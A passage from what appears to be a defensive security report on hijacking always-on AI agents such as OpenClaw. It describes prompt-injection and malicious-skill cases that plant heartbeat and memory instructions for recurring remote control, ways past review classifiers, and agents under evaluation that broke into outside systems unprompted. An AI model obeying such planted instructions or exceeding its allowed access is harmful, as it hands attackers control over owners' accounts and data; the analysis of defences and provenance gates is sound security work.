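If each check-in also has an independent 1% chance of revealing the attack to the owner, the owner will find out within a day 38% of the time and within a week about 97% of the time. Exposure takes 100 check-ins on average, or just over two days. The agent would obey about ten orders in that time, and the chance that it obeys at least one before exposure is about 91%. On these invented numbers, the channel is much more useful for a quick theft than for long-term access.

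These results assume that each check-in succeeds or fails independently of the others. If one agent in ten always obeyed and the other nine never did, the average check-in would still have a 10% chance of success, but a randomly chosen agent would have only a 10% chance of obeying at all that day, however many times it checked in.

| Assumption | Within one day | Within one week |
|---|---|---|
| Each check-in has an independent 10% chance of obedience | 99.4% | Almost 100% |
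| 10% of agents always obey and the rest never do | 10% | 10% |
| Each check-in has an independent 1% chance of exposure | 38% | 97% |
| 1% of agents expose the attack at once and the rest never do | 1% | 1% |

An attacker with 100 hijacked agents gets an average of 480 obeyed check-ins a day under either obedience assumption. Nearly every agent contributes under the first assumption, but only about ten do under the second. The difference matters far more to an individual owner, because under the second assumption their agent either has the weakness or doesn't.

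### Why check-ins are probably not independent

Rehberger's agents fit neither extreme. The agent that stopped following its heartbeat had obeyed earlier and then failed repeatedly, which would be unlikely if it had the same independent chance of obeying at each check-in. Whatever caused the change, its earlier obedience no longer predicted its later behaviour well.

Rehberger suggests that the more often an agent follows the malicious steps, the more it treats them as something the user wants, which may make it more likely to keep obeying. He did not test this separately, but it is plausible for a heartbeat that runs in the main session, because earlier check-ins can remain in the context window. Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved similarly in the *Bad Memory* experiments, where one file with the attacker's code served as a precedent for the next.

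An agent's suspicion can also carry over from one message to later ones. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his OpenClaw assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a file of secrets. It received more than 6,000 emails and never leaked the file (Irarrázaval, 2026, *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*). When the first few emails in a batch were obvious injections, the agent became more suspicious of the rest, so he had to change the setup to process each email in a fresh context. Around the 500th email, the agent also wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise.

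If those 6,000 attempts had been independent, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. They were not independent, because early emails affected how the agent treated later ones, so the data do not support so low a limit. The test also differed from a C2 channel in that Irarrázaval had explicitly told the agent not to reveal secrets or run commands in response to an email, and the attackers were trying to extract a secret, not to arrange regular check-ins.

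Exposure probably also comes in clusters. The OpenClaw agent identified Rehberger's instruction while summarising the day's notes, so the number of summaries may have mattered more there than the number of check-ins. Running each heartbeat in a fresh session would remove some of the carry-over between runs, but the agent's stored notes would still connect them. Nobody can say whether a typical hijacked agent becomes more or less obedient without measuring the same agents repeatedly over days or weeks.

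### MITRE's grades for each part of the channel

Demonstrations show that a technique is possible, but not whether criminals use it. In its February investigation of OpenClaw, MITRE graded techniques as "demonstrated" by researchers or "realized" in real incidents.

| Part of an attack | MITRE's grade, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Demonstrated |
| Poisoning of the agent's memory or conversation | Demonstrated |
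| Changes to the agent's configuration | Demonstrated |
| Poisoned skills and other third-party software | Realized |
| Theft of data through the agent's tools | Realized |

The investigation's table has no entry for command and control (C2). The investigation summarises HiddenLayer's attack separately, and PromptRiskDB classes that case as an exercise. Researchers also produced Agent Commander and the two C2 cases that Brodt and colleagues counted. MITRE's grades are almost ten months old, and more recent reports are relevant to several of them.

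### Criminal interest and hostile text on the web

Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, from July 2026, describes criminals advertising tools for indirect prompt injection on closed forums. The tools generate hostile emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, and subscriptions start at about $150 a month. One test PDF contained an instruction to send all spreadsheets to an outside address, though Proofpoint considered it debatable whether an agent would process text in that part of the file. The examples are designed for single thefts, not to keep an agent waiting for further orders. Proofpoint speculates that most criminals have had little reason to change their methods because deceiving people still works well.

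The security company Bitsight followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) reports that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting models to tools) rose by 67%. Because the figure combines all three subjects and counts only mentions, it cannot show how much indirect injection grew or whether anyone used it successfully.

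Hostile text has also appeared outside the forums. *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (Help Net Security) reports that Google and Forcepoint researchers found injections on ordinary web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. These findings suggest that "demonstrated" is an outdated label for injection attempts, though they do not by themselves show that an agent obeyed.

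A case from the company Forever Security comes closer to a complete attack. Its researchers say they found a hostile AGENTS.md file, disguised as engineering notes, in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the file directed the agent to install a malicious software package and steal session tokens, which can give access to logged-in accounts. The researchers stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage and later reproduced it with Codex and Claude Code, but they could not determine how the file got there. Even if their account is right, the attacker used an instruction file to deliver ordinary malware, not to maintain control through prompts.

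Companies with no criminal purpose also inject instructions. In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud acknowledged that its command-line tool had returned error messages containing instructions for AI agents to send back their own instructions and details of the user's computer. The company called this a measure against automated abuse and promised to stop sending such prompts. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) found no sign that any agent had complied. The messages set up no recurring check-in, but they reached agents through an official tool that users had reason to trust.

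### Malicious skills

The evidence of real attacks is much stronger for skills. In early February 2026, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* reported hundreds of actively malicious OpenClaw skills. *ClawdPwned* identified 49 of 2,556 skills on ClawHub, or about 2%, as likely malicious. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, cites a figure of about 17% from Bitdefender's analysis of the platform's first weeks. The two audits used different samples, so the gap does not show a trend.

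Most of these skills carried out conventional attacks. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* sorts the samples from one large campaign into malware downloads, remote command lines and data theft. Unit 42 adds that some early skills registered an operating-system task, so their control channel kept working after the owner removed the skill. The agent, or a user following the skill's setup instructions, started the malware, which then communicated with the attacker directly.

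VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes two skills that relied more heavily on the agent. One, wake-up, installed a HEARTBEAT.md file that made the agent contact a server every four hours to receive new instructions and upload data. The skill also encouraged the agent to recruit others. The second, devinism, had an installer that added text to SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, where it could remain after the owner deleted the skill.

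Wake-up meets both of Brodt and colleagues' conditions for C2 through prompts, because its instructions persist and the agent regularly fetches new ones. It was also publicly available, outside any laboratory. But VirusTotal thought it was probably an art project or a social experiment, and devinism's author described that skill as a harmless demonstration. Someone had to install each skill, whereas the HiddenLayer attack only required the agent to read a page. VirusTotal doesn't say how many times either skill was installed.

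The closest case with a clear profit motive is money-radar, a skill that Unit 42 found on ClawHub between February and May 2026. It offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. On each use, the skill had the agent fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's site and recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could alter the advice of every agent with the skill at any time by changing the list. This was a narrow kind of remote control, since Unit 42 describes no new tasks sent through the list, and the agent fetched it only when it used the skill.

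Later surveys suggest that hostile instructions have become common within malicious skills. Ox Security examined 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that 26% of the agent skills Ox flagged contained prompt injection or tool poisoning (hostile instructions in a tool's description), and that 44% directed agents to send data out. These percentages don't apply to all skills, and sending data out is not enough for C2.

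### Confirmed command and control through prompts

A limited search of public reports up to early December 2026 found no confirmed case of a criminal hijacking an agent through indirect prompt injection and then continuing to send it orders through the agent's own features.

The year's large incidents took other forms. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* summarises three that OWASP highlighted in its third-quarter review. In two of them, agents under evaluation at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems without an external attacker directing them. In the third, self-spreading malware exploited the configuration files of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor, which gave it opportunities to run repeatedly. Criminals do therefore use agents' files for persistence, but in that incident the files helped to run conventional code.

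The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has occurred. Few organisations record the text their agents read, and Rehberger warns that working out why an agent took a particular action is extremely difficult without such records. An investigator who finds stolen credentials and an ordinary web request from the agent may never learn that a stored instruction connected them. Still, researchers found many malicious skills and a lot of planted web text within months of OpenClaw's release, so a large campaign of prompt-level control would probably have left some public trace.

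## Limits on what an agent may write, schedule and contact

Owners and developers can break a remote-control channel by stopping hostile text from reaching the agent, being stored or being reactivated, by cutting off the supply of orders, or by limiting the agent's access to the host. Any of these measures usually makes the agent less useful.

Brodt and colleagues rated 21 kinds of defence by effect and by how much they restrict the application. The table regroups ten of them by the link they break.

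| Link | Measure | Effect | Loss of usability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Training the model to resist | Makes success less likely | Low |
| Entry | Filters on incoming text | Makes success less likely | Low |
| Entry | A plan fixed before the agent reads outside text | Makes success less likely | Medium |
| Entry | Separate processing of instructions and data | Prevents | High |
| Storage | Filters on stored or retrieved text | Makes success less likely | Low |
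| Storage | User confirmation of lasting changes | Makes success less likely | Medium |
| Storage | Frequent resets | Limits the damage afterwards | High |
| Orders | Fixed rules on tool use | Prevents or makes less likely, depending on strictness | Low to high |
| Reach | Only the tools that each step needs | Makes success less likely | Medium |
| Reach | Sandboxing | Prevents | High |

Brodt and colleagues conclude that strong prevention reduces usability. Of 21 measures, they count only three that address command and control (C2), and none deals specifically with timers.

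### Model resistance to injection

Training a model to give outside text less authority places almost no burden on the user, and recent test results are good. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 injection scenarios, ten times each, on models in Claude Code and Codex, using the versions available on 17 July 2026. They counted an attack as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm, such as data theft or fraud. In Claude Code's auto mode, software scans the text that tools return for likely injections, and a classifier reviews each action before it runs.

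The table also includes the result for Claude Opus 4.5 from the public contest that OpenClaw cites. The last two columns are illustrative calculations that assume each hostile text is an independent attempt.

| Model and mode | Success per attempt | Hostile texts for an even chance of success | Chance within a year, at one hostile text a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with full access | 19.03% | 4 | Almost 100% |
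| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with automatic review | 5.83% | 12 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, public contest | 0.5% | 139 | 84% |
| Latest Claude models without permission checks | 0.09% on average | 770 | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model | At least 167 | At most 78% |

The limits in the last row reflect the size of the test. Zero successes in 720 independent attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 0.42%. Because the attempts repeated only 72 scenarios, they provide less evidence about unfamiliar attacks than 720 different scenarios would.

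The chance that an attack succeeds depends on how many hostile texts the agent reads and how good they are. The thousands of harmless emails and web pages it may also read do not affect that chance. At a 0.09% success rate, an attacker who sent one hostile email a day would probably fail for a whole year, while a campaign of 770 emails would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. A low rate therefore gives real protection against occasional attacks but much less against someone who keeps trying. An attacker can also test texts on their own copy of the agent and send only one that works.

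The test used attacks optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and the testers did not adapt them to the newer models. Maloyan and Namiot cite research in which adaptive attacks on defences inside the context window succeeded at least 90% of the time across twelve settings, although they note that this research concerned jailbreaks. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison. It says that OpenAI updated Codex's automatic review shortly before the results appeared.

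The definition of success matters even more for command and control (C2). Auto mode's classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Saving a line in a local notes file is none of these, so the zero result does not rule out an attacker planting an instruction there. The classifier would be more likely to catch the agent later checking in with an unfamiliar server.

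In the contest, smaller Claude models resisted attacks nearly as well as the largest, Opus. According to OpenClaw, attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5. An owner who ran the heartbeat on Haiku instead of Opus would have faced slightly more than twice the risk per attempt.

### Filters and fixed plans

A content filter examines text before the main model reads it. McCauley and colleagues recommend a trained classifier over lists of forbidden patterns, which attackers can easily avoid. They also warn that the injection can also manipulate a language model used as a judge. Filters place little burden on the user, but their developers have to update them as attacks change. A filter is least likely to catch an instruction that resembles ordinary business, such as a request to copy an accountant on future invoices.

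The agent can also be required to settle its plan before it reads anything untrusted. If the owner asks for a summary of a page, the plan might contain one fetch and one reply, and text on the page cannot add a command to it. Brodt and colleagues point out that the text can still influence the details of a planned step, such as the address in a message. It can also leave a conditional instruction that takes effect in a later exchange.

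Fixed plans don't suit always-on agents well. An owner who tells an agent to check the mail and deal with anything urgent wants it to choose its next step after reading the messages. A plan made beforehand either leaves out useful actions or allows so many actions that it offers little protection.

### Write xor execute

In conventional computing, write xor execute means that no area of memory may be both writable and executable, so an attacker who writes code into memory cannot simply run it.

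McCauley and colleagues apply the rule to the text that governs an agent, which in OpenClaw included instruction files, skills and tools. They propose a barrier that the agent cannot bypass, and user approval for changes to skills, tools and the system prompt. If only SOUL.md were locked, an attacker could still edit a skill.

The barrier has to cover commands as well as file-editing tools, since HiddenLayer's script changed HEARTBEAT.md from the command line. OpenClaw's sandbox can provide this barrier, but the owner must first turn it on. According to OpenClaw's July 2026 documentation, sandboxed tools cannot access the agent's real workspace by default, and a read-only option lets them read it but not change it. OpenClaw's security audit, a command that checks an installation's settings, warns owners who have disabled file editing but left unsandboxed commands available.

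Protecting the files in this way would have stopped HiddenLayer's script from adding its check-in instruction. The script could still have stolen whatever it could reach during that first run. Hostile emails would also stay in the mailbox, where a later search could retrieve them.

A strict rule is most limiting for an agent that is supposed to learn. If the agent works out how to repair a failing backup, it must ask the owner before saving the procedure as a skill, or work it out again next time. The same applies when the owner corrects its tone and expects the correction to last.

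A compromise is to make the agent's rules read-only and let it write facts to a separate memory. This is weaker than the separation of code and data in conventional computing, because a processor can be set to run only what is in a permitted area, whereas a model may act on any text it reads. "The owner sends invoice copies to this address" is worded as a fact but works as an instruction. In the *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* experiment, the attacker's text went into a user profile, which this compromise would probably leave writable.

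Owners could review memory entries before the agent saves them. In that experiment, a review would at least have shown the owner a change the agent did not mention. Brodt and colleagues consider user confirmation a way to reduce the risk rather than prevent the attack, because people make mistakes. A planted preference may look like the dozens of real ones around it. Regular memory resets would remove such an entry without anyone having to recognise it, but they would also remove the real preferences.

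### Timers and background sessions

Requiring approval for new timers would rarely interrupt the owner, because most people set up only a few recurring jobs. The approval request is useful only if it shows the whole job, including where its results will go. In Maloyan and Namiot's health-check scenario, the owner had asked for the job but had no reason to know that the destination address came from a stranger.

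OpenClaw's July documentation still restricted the scheduler to the owner, but that does not stop a job the owner requests because of a hostile email. Nous Research documents that Hermes Agent cannot create jobs during scheduled runs, but this restriction does not stop the original hijacked job from running.

Neither limit would have stopped the HiddenLayer channel, which used an existing heartbeat. An approval rule for timers must therefore also cover changes to the instructions an existing timer carries out. It must cover the operating system's scheduler as well.

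Running background work in separate sessions, which was still optional in OpenClaw in July 2026, would have blocked the main route in Zhang and colleagues' memory experiments. Separate sessions do not help if the hostile text is in a file that every session loads. They also make the heartbeat less useful, because it no longer has access to what the owner has mentioned in conversation.

### Integrations and permitted destinations

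People add chat services even less often than timers, so asking the owner to confirm each one would rarely interrupt them. A confirmation that named both the new Telegram bot and the account allowed to instruct it would have given Zenity's victim a chance to stop the attack. The owner must confirm through a channel the agent doesn't control, because an agent that can edit the configuration file directly can add a service without asking.

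The limits on OpenClaw's configuration tool, described earlier, also stop the agent from using that tool to add a new integration. They initially inconvenienced the owner little, because in July 2026 OpenClaw still let the agent change minor settings, such as how much it reasons and whether it responds in a group only when someone mentions it.

A list of permitted destinations can keep an agent from fetching an attacker's orders. It would have blocked HiddenLayer's control server if it had covered the agent's commands and browser as well as its page-fetching tool. But attackers can put orders on a permitted site, as Rehberger did with GitHub in ZombAI, and a large service may be too useful to exclude despite that risk.

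The list also hinders an agent meant to do research, because the sites it will need can't be known in advance. A shorter list for unattended runs might interfere less. A heartbeat that only checks mail and the calendar does not need the open web, and the owner could allow wider browsing during a conversation. OpenClaw's default browser policy in July instead blocked private and internal addresses, which protects the owner's network but leaves an attacker's public server reachable.

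### Sandboxes, separate machines and limited accounts

Brodt and colleagues count sandboxing among the few measures that prevent an effect instead of making it less likely. If OpenClaw's tools had run in a sandbox with its July defaults, HiddenLayer's script would not have found the real workspace or, presumably, the file of API keys. But a sandboxed agent also loses access to the owner's files and installed programs, which are often the reason for running it on a personal computer. Each folder the owner shares with the sandbox restores some usefulness and some risk. OpenClaw also has an "elevated" mode, which runs commands outside the sandbox for senders the owner has approved.

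Running the agent on a dedicated machine or under a separate user account avoids part of this trade-off, because the agent can have full command access there without touching the owner's main files. However, the attacker can still use any account the owner connects to the agent. Letting the agent read a mailbox but not send from it limits the damage further, but the owner then has to send every reply by hand.

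McCauley and colleagues recommend replacing the general command tool with separate tools for specific jobs. A tool that converts images cannot download a script, and a log of its use is easier to audit than a list of arbitrary commands. But the owner can no longer ask for something the developers did not foresee.

### Why a sandboxed agent can still mislead a privileged one

Some designs divide the work between agents. OpenClaw, for example, recommends using a "reader agent" without access to dangerous tools to summarise untrusted content for the main agent. An injection cannot make the reader run a command, but it could carry over into the summary, which the main agent reads with all its own tools available.

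A web page might state that a report is complete only after the user has saved a certain address for daily updates. The sandboxed agent that reads the page may include this in its summary as a useful detail. The main agent then receives it from another of the owner's agents, without the oddities of the original page that might have raised suspicion. The instruction can therefore reach the main agent even when the sandbox works as intended.

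Limiting the reader's output to fixed fields, such as a date, an amount and a yes or no, leaves less room for an instruction. Brodt and colleagues similarly note that schemas for user input reduce confusion but do not rule out abuse within a permitted field. But an owner who wants a readable summary needs at least one free-text field, which could still carry an instruction.

Shared storage provides another route. OpenClaw has a non-default setting that gives a sandboxed group session write access to the agent's workspace. Maloyan and Namiot found in the April code that a skill saved under this setting goes into the host folder from which the owner's main session loads its skills. The main session, which has access to the host, may later follow that skill even though the group session never leaves its sandbox.

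According to OpenClaw's September documentation, agents can also message each other by default, and an empty list of permitted pairs allows every pair. OpenClaw's Gmail connection gives each email its own session, which keeps one message from influencing the next, but the agent handling the email keeps its usual tools. Owners have to restrict messaging between agents and the email agent's tools themselves.

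### Approval fatigue

Many of these measures require the owner's approval, and people stop reading requests they see too often. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the figure alone does not prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention to some requests than to others.

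In a controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task and told them that it was an evaluation, but not what it measured. In each session, Anthropic replaced one approval prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they risked less than someone working on their own computer. The study also supported a product change that Anthropic wanted to make. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within sessions. Users also bypass the prompts altogether, and started a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in a mode that skips permission checks.

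Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study. Fatigue does not affect a model that reviews commands, but an attacker can study the model and try to mislead it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic examples. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so these figures do not measure the miss rate in everyday use.

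OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* describes a similar optional mode, available by May 2026. Commands on an approved list run immediately, and a reviewing model examines the rest. It can allow a single low-risk command and refers anything doubtful to a person. The reviewer receives the command, its arguments, the working folder and some technical details. OpenClaw's description does not list the owner's request among these inputs, so the reviewer has little basis for judging whether the owner wanted the command.

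Always-on agents also run when nobody is there to approve commands. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, version 2026.6.9 by default blocked commands that required approval if no approval interface was reachable. This is safer, but overnight jobs that need approval then fail, which gives owners who want them to run a reason to turn approvals off.

These findings favour asking the owner to approve rare, lasting changes rather than every command. An owner who gets one request a month to add a timer, a chat account or a standing instruction has more reason to read it than someone who is asked to approve fifty commands in an afternoon. No study described here has tested this approach on an always-on agent.

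### OpenClaw's safeguards from February to November 2026

OpenClaw added many safeguards during the year but kept unattended command execution as the default for a single trusted owner.

| Safeguard | February 2026 | Code of 27 April 2026 | Later documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers around outside content | On content from web hooks, Gmail and some tools; near-copies got through | Uniquely numbered markers and a warning, read only by the model | July: removal of common imitation role markers as well |
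| Command approval | No prompts | Available for host commands, but not for the scheduler, memory or skills | May and July: no prompts by default; optional review by a model |
| Scheduling | Not part of HiddenLayer's findings | Owner only | July: still owner only, and OpenClaw advises denying it to agents that handle untrusted content |
| Sandbox | Off unless the owner enabled it | Group sessions sandboxed by design | July and September: owners must opt in |

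The April approvals checked which command the agent was trying to run, but not where the instruction to run it came from. Provenance rules try to close that gap. Maloyan and Namiot's baseline configuration assumes that the owner confirms each tool's first use, but OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* for version 2026.5.7, released soon afterwards, lists running commands without prompts as the default. An owner who kept the default settings probably had less protection than the baseline implies.

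Removing imitation role markers addresses a real weakness, since copied markers helped the HiddenLayer injection. OpenClaw describes the change as closing one specific bypass, not as a general defence. In its July guidance, OpenClaw advises owners to decide first who can reach the agent, then where it can act, and to assume that someone can manipulate the model.

OpenClaw's October overview described its defaults as conservative. That is fair for incoming access, because in an ordinary installation the gateway accepts only local connections. But restrictions on who can message the agent do not apply to a hostile web page that the owner asks it to read.

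Owners can choose a much stricter setup, the "hardened baseline" in OpenClaw's July documentation, which denies the agent command execution, file tools, automation and the ability to start other agents. This would block most of the steps in the HiddenLayer and Zenity attacks. The agent can still hold a conversation, but it cannot edit a document, run a program or set a reminder until the owner restores those tools one by one.

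## Deciding by the origin of an instruction: provenance gates

In the health-check scenario, OpenClaw confirmed that the owner had asked for the job but did not check where the destination address came from. In May 2026 Maloyan and Namiot proposed a provenance gate that would make this check. The agent software records the source of everything the agent reads. Before an action with lasting or outside effects, the gate checks which sources contributed to the action. If any source is untrusted and the owner has not approved the action, the gate refuses it.

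### The confused deputy

The underlying weakness is much older than AI agents. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write usage statistics to a system folder, which also held the billing records. One user, who had no right to change the billing file, named it as the destination. The compiler overwrote it because the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

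The compiler was a confused deputy because it used its own authority for a user who lacked it. Lecture slides from Aarhus University (2023) quote Hardy's diagnosis that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", its user and its own licence to write in the system folder. According to the slides, extra checks inside the compiler don't solve the problem, because a ban on writing to other folders would block legitimate uses and a ban on writing to that one file would miss other sensitive files.

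The agent in the health-check scenario has the same problem, because it combines the owner's authority with a stranger's address. Hardy concluded from the Tymshare episode that systems need capabilities, which combine a file's name with permission to use it. An address in an email carries no such permission, so Maloyan and Namiot track who supplied it. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally relate protection against confused deputies to information-flow integrity, which limits how untrusted data can influence trusted results. The gate applies information-flow integrity to agents.

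### Source tags and how they spread

The agent software gives each incoming item a source tag that records the channel, the person or account responsible, and the device. The owner decides which pairs of person and device to trust. The trusted set, T, contains every tag with one of those pairs, whatever the channel. Trusting a whole channel would be too broad, because the owner and a stranger may both use email.

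The tag depends on how the messaging connection authenticated the sender, not on anything written in the message. An email disguised as the owner's own note, as in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, should therefore not receive the owner's tag. But a tag identifies only the immediate sender. If a trusted colleague forwards a hostile newsletter, the newsletter's text would presumably arrive with the colleague's tag.

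Tags apply to anything the software can show the model, including memories, skills, files, settings and earlier parts of the conversation. A derived item inherits the sources of everything that shaped it. Let τ(b) be the tags that item b received on arrival, and Π(b) all the sources that have contributed to it. If the agent makes a new item d from items b₁ to bₙ, then

Π(d) = τ(b₁) ∪ Π(b₁) ∪ … ∪ τ(bₙ) ∪ Π(bₙ)

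where ∪ combines sets. A summary of a colleague's email and a stranger's web page has both people as sources. Further rewriting can add sources but never remove them.

The same rule applies to the model's own output. Otherwise a model could restate an attacker's note in a tool call and make it look like new text, which Maloyan and Namiot call "paraphrase laundering". The software can't reliably determine which words influenced the model, so it attributes each tool call to everything that has appeared in the context window since the session began.

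### The decision rule

The gate uses a fixed list of action types. An action belongs on the list if its effects leave the agent's process, last beyond the session or change something that someone else will later read. Examples are sending a message, contacting a website, changing a scheduled task, editing a skill and running most commands. The gate refuses any unlisted operation that changes stored data or settings.

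A listed action may run only if it is well formed and either all its sources are trusted or the owner has approved that exact action. "Well formed" means that the software can list everything that contributed to the action and knows a source for each item. In symbols, for an action α,

Allow(α) ⇔ kind(α) ∈ C ∧ wf(α) ∧ (Π(α) ⊆ T ∨ attest(α))

C is the list of action types, wf(α) means the action α is well formed, Π(α) is the union of the action's sources, and attest(α) means a valid approval exists. The symbol ∈ means "is in", ⊆ "is contained in", ∧ "and", and ∨ "or".

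The rule does not depend on whether the action looks harmful, so persuasive wording has no effect on it. For the same reason, the gate would stop a genuine health check from the owner's IT department unless the owner trusted the sender or approved the job.

Saving a note to memory is not a listed action, so the software stores the note with its sources, and the gate decides only when the note contributes to a listed action. A hostile instruction can therefore still enter memory, but it keeps a tag identifying the attacker as its source.

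### Approval of one exact action

An approval contains a fingerprint of the action, a random number for one use only, an expiry time and the identity of the person who gave it. The fingerprint is a hash, a short value that in practice changes whenever its input changes:

δ(α) = H(kind, contributing items, arguments, target, device)

H is SHA-256, a standard hash function. The software computes the hash after filling in default settings and standardising the format, so the approval covers what will run. If the owner approves a job that reports to one address and a hijacked model substitutes a different address, the hashes no longer match. The hash also covers the contributing items, so an approval given for one set of inputs can't authorise an identical-looking action based on different inputs.

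Before an action runs, the gate marks its approval as used. Otherwise, one approval to send a file would let the agent send it repeatedly until the approval expired.

The model must not be able to issue approvals, because an attacker who controlled its output could then approve their own request. Maloyan and Namiot require approvals to come from a separate companion device that proves its identity through its hardware. The device displays the whole action, though the owner may still overlook a wrong address in a long description.

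Recurring jobs raise a difficulty that Maloyan and Namiot don't discuss. Sending the daily report is itself a listed action, and the job inherits the email's source, so the rule, read literally, would require a new approval every day, even after the owner had approved the job. A practical version would probably need to let the owner approve a limited series of reports to one address.

### The rule applied to the emailed health check

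When the owner says "set up that daily health check we got the email about", four items contribute to the new job.

| Contributing item | Sources |
|---|---|
| The owner's request | Owner |
| The note retrieved from memory | Email sender |
| The text of the model's tool call | Owner and email sender |
| The job's contents, including the address | Owner and email sender |

The union is {owner, email sender}. If the owner trusts only themselves, the union is not contained in T, and since there is no approval, the gate refuses the job. It does so without anyone having to recognise the address as hostile. Deleting the original email would not change the result, because the note still carries the sender's tag.

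Now suppose the owner opens a new session and asks for a reminder every morning to water the plants. If the instruction files and memories in the context window also come only from the owner, the union is {owner} and the job runs without approval.

The rule would also have blocked the command that started HiddenLayer's attack. The hostile web page was in the context window when the model called the command tool, so the page's publisher would have counted as one of the command's sources.

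### Four levels of protection

Maloyan and Namiot compare four levels, which they call D0 to D3.

| Level | What the agent software does | Result for the emailed job |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | Tracks no sources | The job runs |
| D1 | Shows source labels to the model and asks it to refuse untrusted requests | The model decides |
| D2 | Enforces the rule outside the model | The gate refuses the job unless the owner approves it |
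| D3 | Adds a signed list of permitted actions for each skill | Same as D2, with further limits on skills |

They treat OpenClaw's warning about external content as a working example of D1, but it rarely stopped the model in their probe. The probe did not test a label naming the stranger as the source of the address, so a fuller version of D1 might do better.

D3 is meant for agents that write their own skills. A trusted person signs each skill's list when the owner installs the skill, and the gate checks any change to the list, so a skill can't quietly give itself new powers. D3 also adopts Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which lets a skill do at most two of three things without explicit approval: process untrusted content, change stored data or settings, and communicate with the outside. For example, a news skill could read web pages and post a summary, but it could not also edit the owner's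 files.

### What the soundness theorem assumes

Maloyan and Namiot prove that every action D2 allows either comes only from trusted sources or has a fresh approval from a trusted person for that exact action. The proof follows the decision rule closely, so the guarantee depends mainly on seven assumptions about the surrounding software.

| Assumption | What can happen if it fails |
|---|---|
| Every read or write of a tracked item passes through a checkpoint | An action avoids the gate, or an item loses its sources |
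| Tags come from authenticated senders, and the model can't edit them | Hostile text carries the owner's tag |
| The software lists everything that contributed to an action, or refuses the action | A hostile source is missing from the union |
| Approvals arrive only through the separate channel | The model approves its own actions |
| The software verifies who issued each approval | An attacker forges an approval |
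| The software keeps a permanent record of used approvals | An attacker reuses an approval |
| The hash function is secure and its input has a consistent format | An approval for one action fits another |

The first assumption, complete mediation, is probably the hardest to meet. The design has ten checkpoints, or hooks. Five keep the tags up to date as messages, memories and skills enter or change, and the other five decide on tool calls, commands, file writes, schedule changes and outgoing traffic. If a skill runs a program that writes directly to the disk, no hook runs, so the gate can't block the write. Maloyan and Namiot therefore require a sandbox around the agent.

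Even an approved command can create such a gap. In Cisco's MemoryTrap attack, approving the exact installation command would not have stopped the installed code from overwriting Claude Code's memory files. The gate treats a new untagged file as untrusted, but an altered memory file is more dangerous because it might keep its earlier, trusted tag unless the software detects the change.

The theorem also doesn't imply that the permitted actions are safe. If an attacker takes over a trusted colleague's account and device, the attacker's instructions arrive with a trusted tag.

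### What Maloyan and Namiot built and tested

They published a working version of the gate's decision function with 42 automated tests.

| Number of tests | What they check |
|---|---|
| 23 | The gate's rules, including its refusal of a reused approval |
| 3 | A simulated agent, in which D0 and D1 let the hostile job through and D2 refuses it |
| 13 | Whether the lines of OpenClaw code that the argument relies on exist in the April version |
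| 3 | A connection to the scheduler, which refuses the hostile job and allows one built only from the owner's words |

The connection to the scheduler implements five of the ten hooks: incoming messages, memory writes, memory retrieval, tool calls and schedule changes. The five missing hooks cover skill creation, skill loading, commands, file writes and outgoing traffic. HiddenLayer's and Zenity's attacks relied heavily on commands and file changes, so the published code does not yet cover the main routes those attacks used. The code also uses stand-ins for OpenClaw's scheduler functions. The tests therefore show that it follows its specification in this scenario, but they do not show that a working OpenClaw agent would resist attack.

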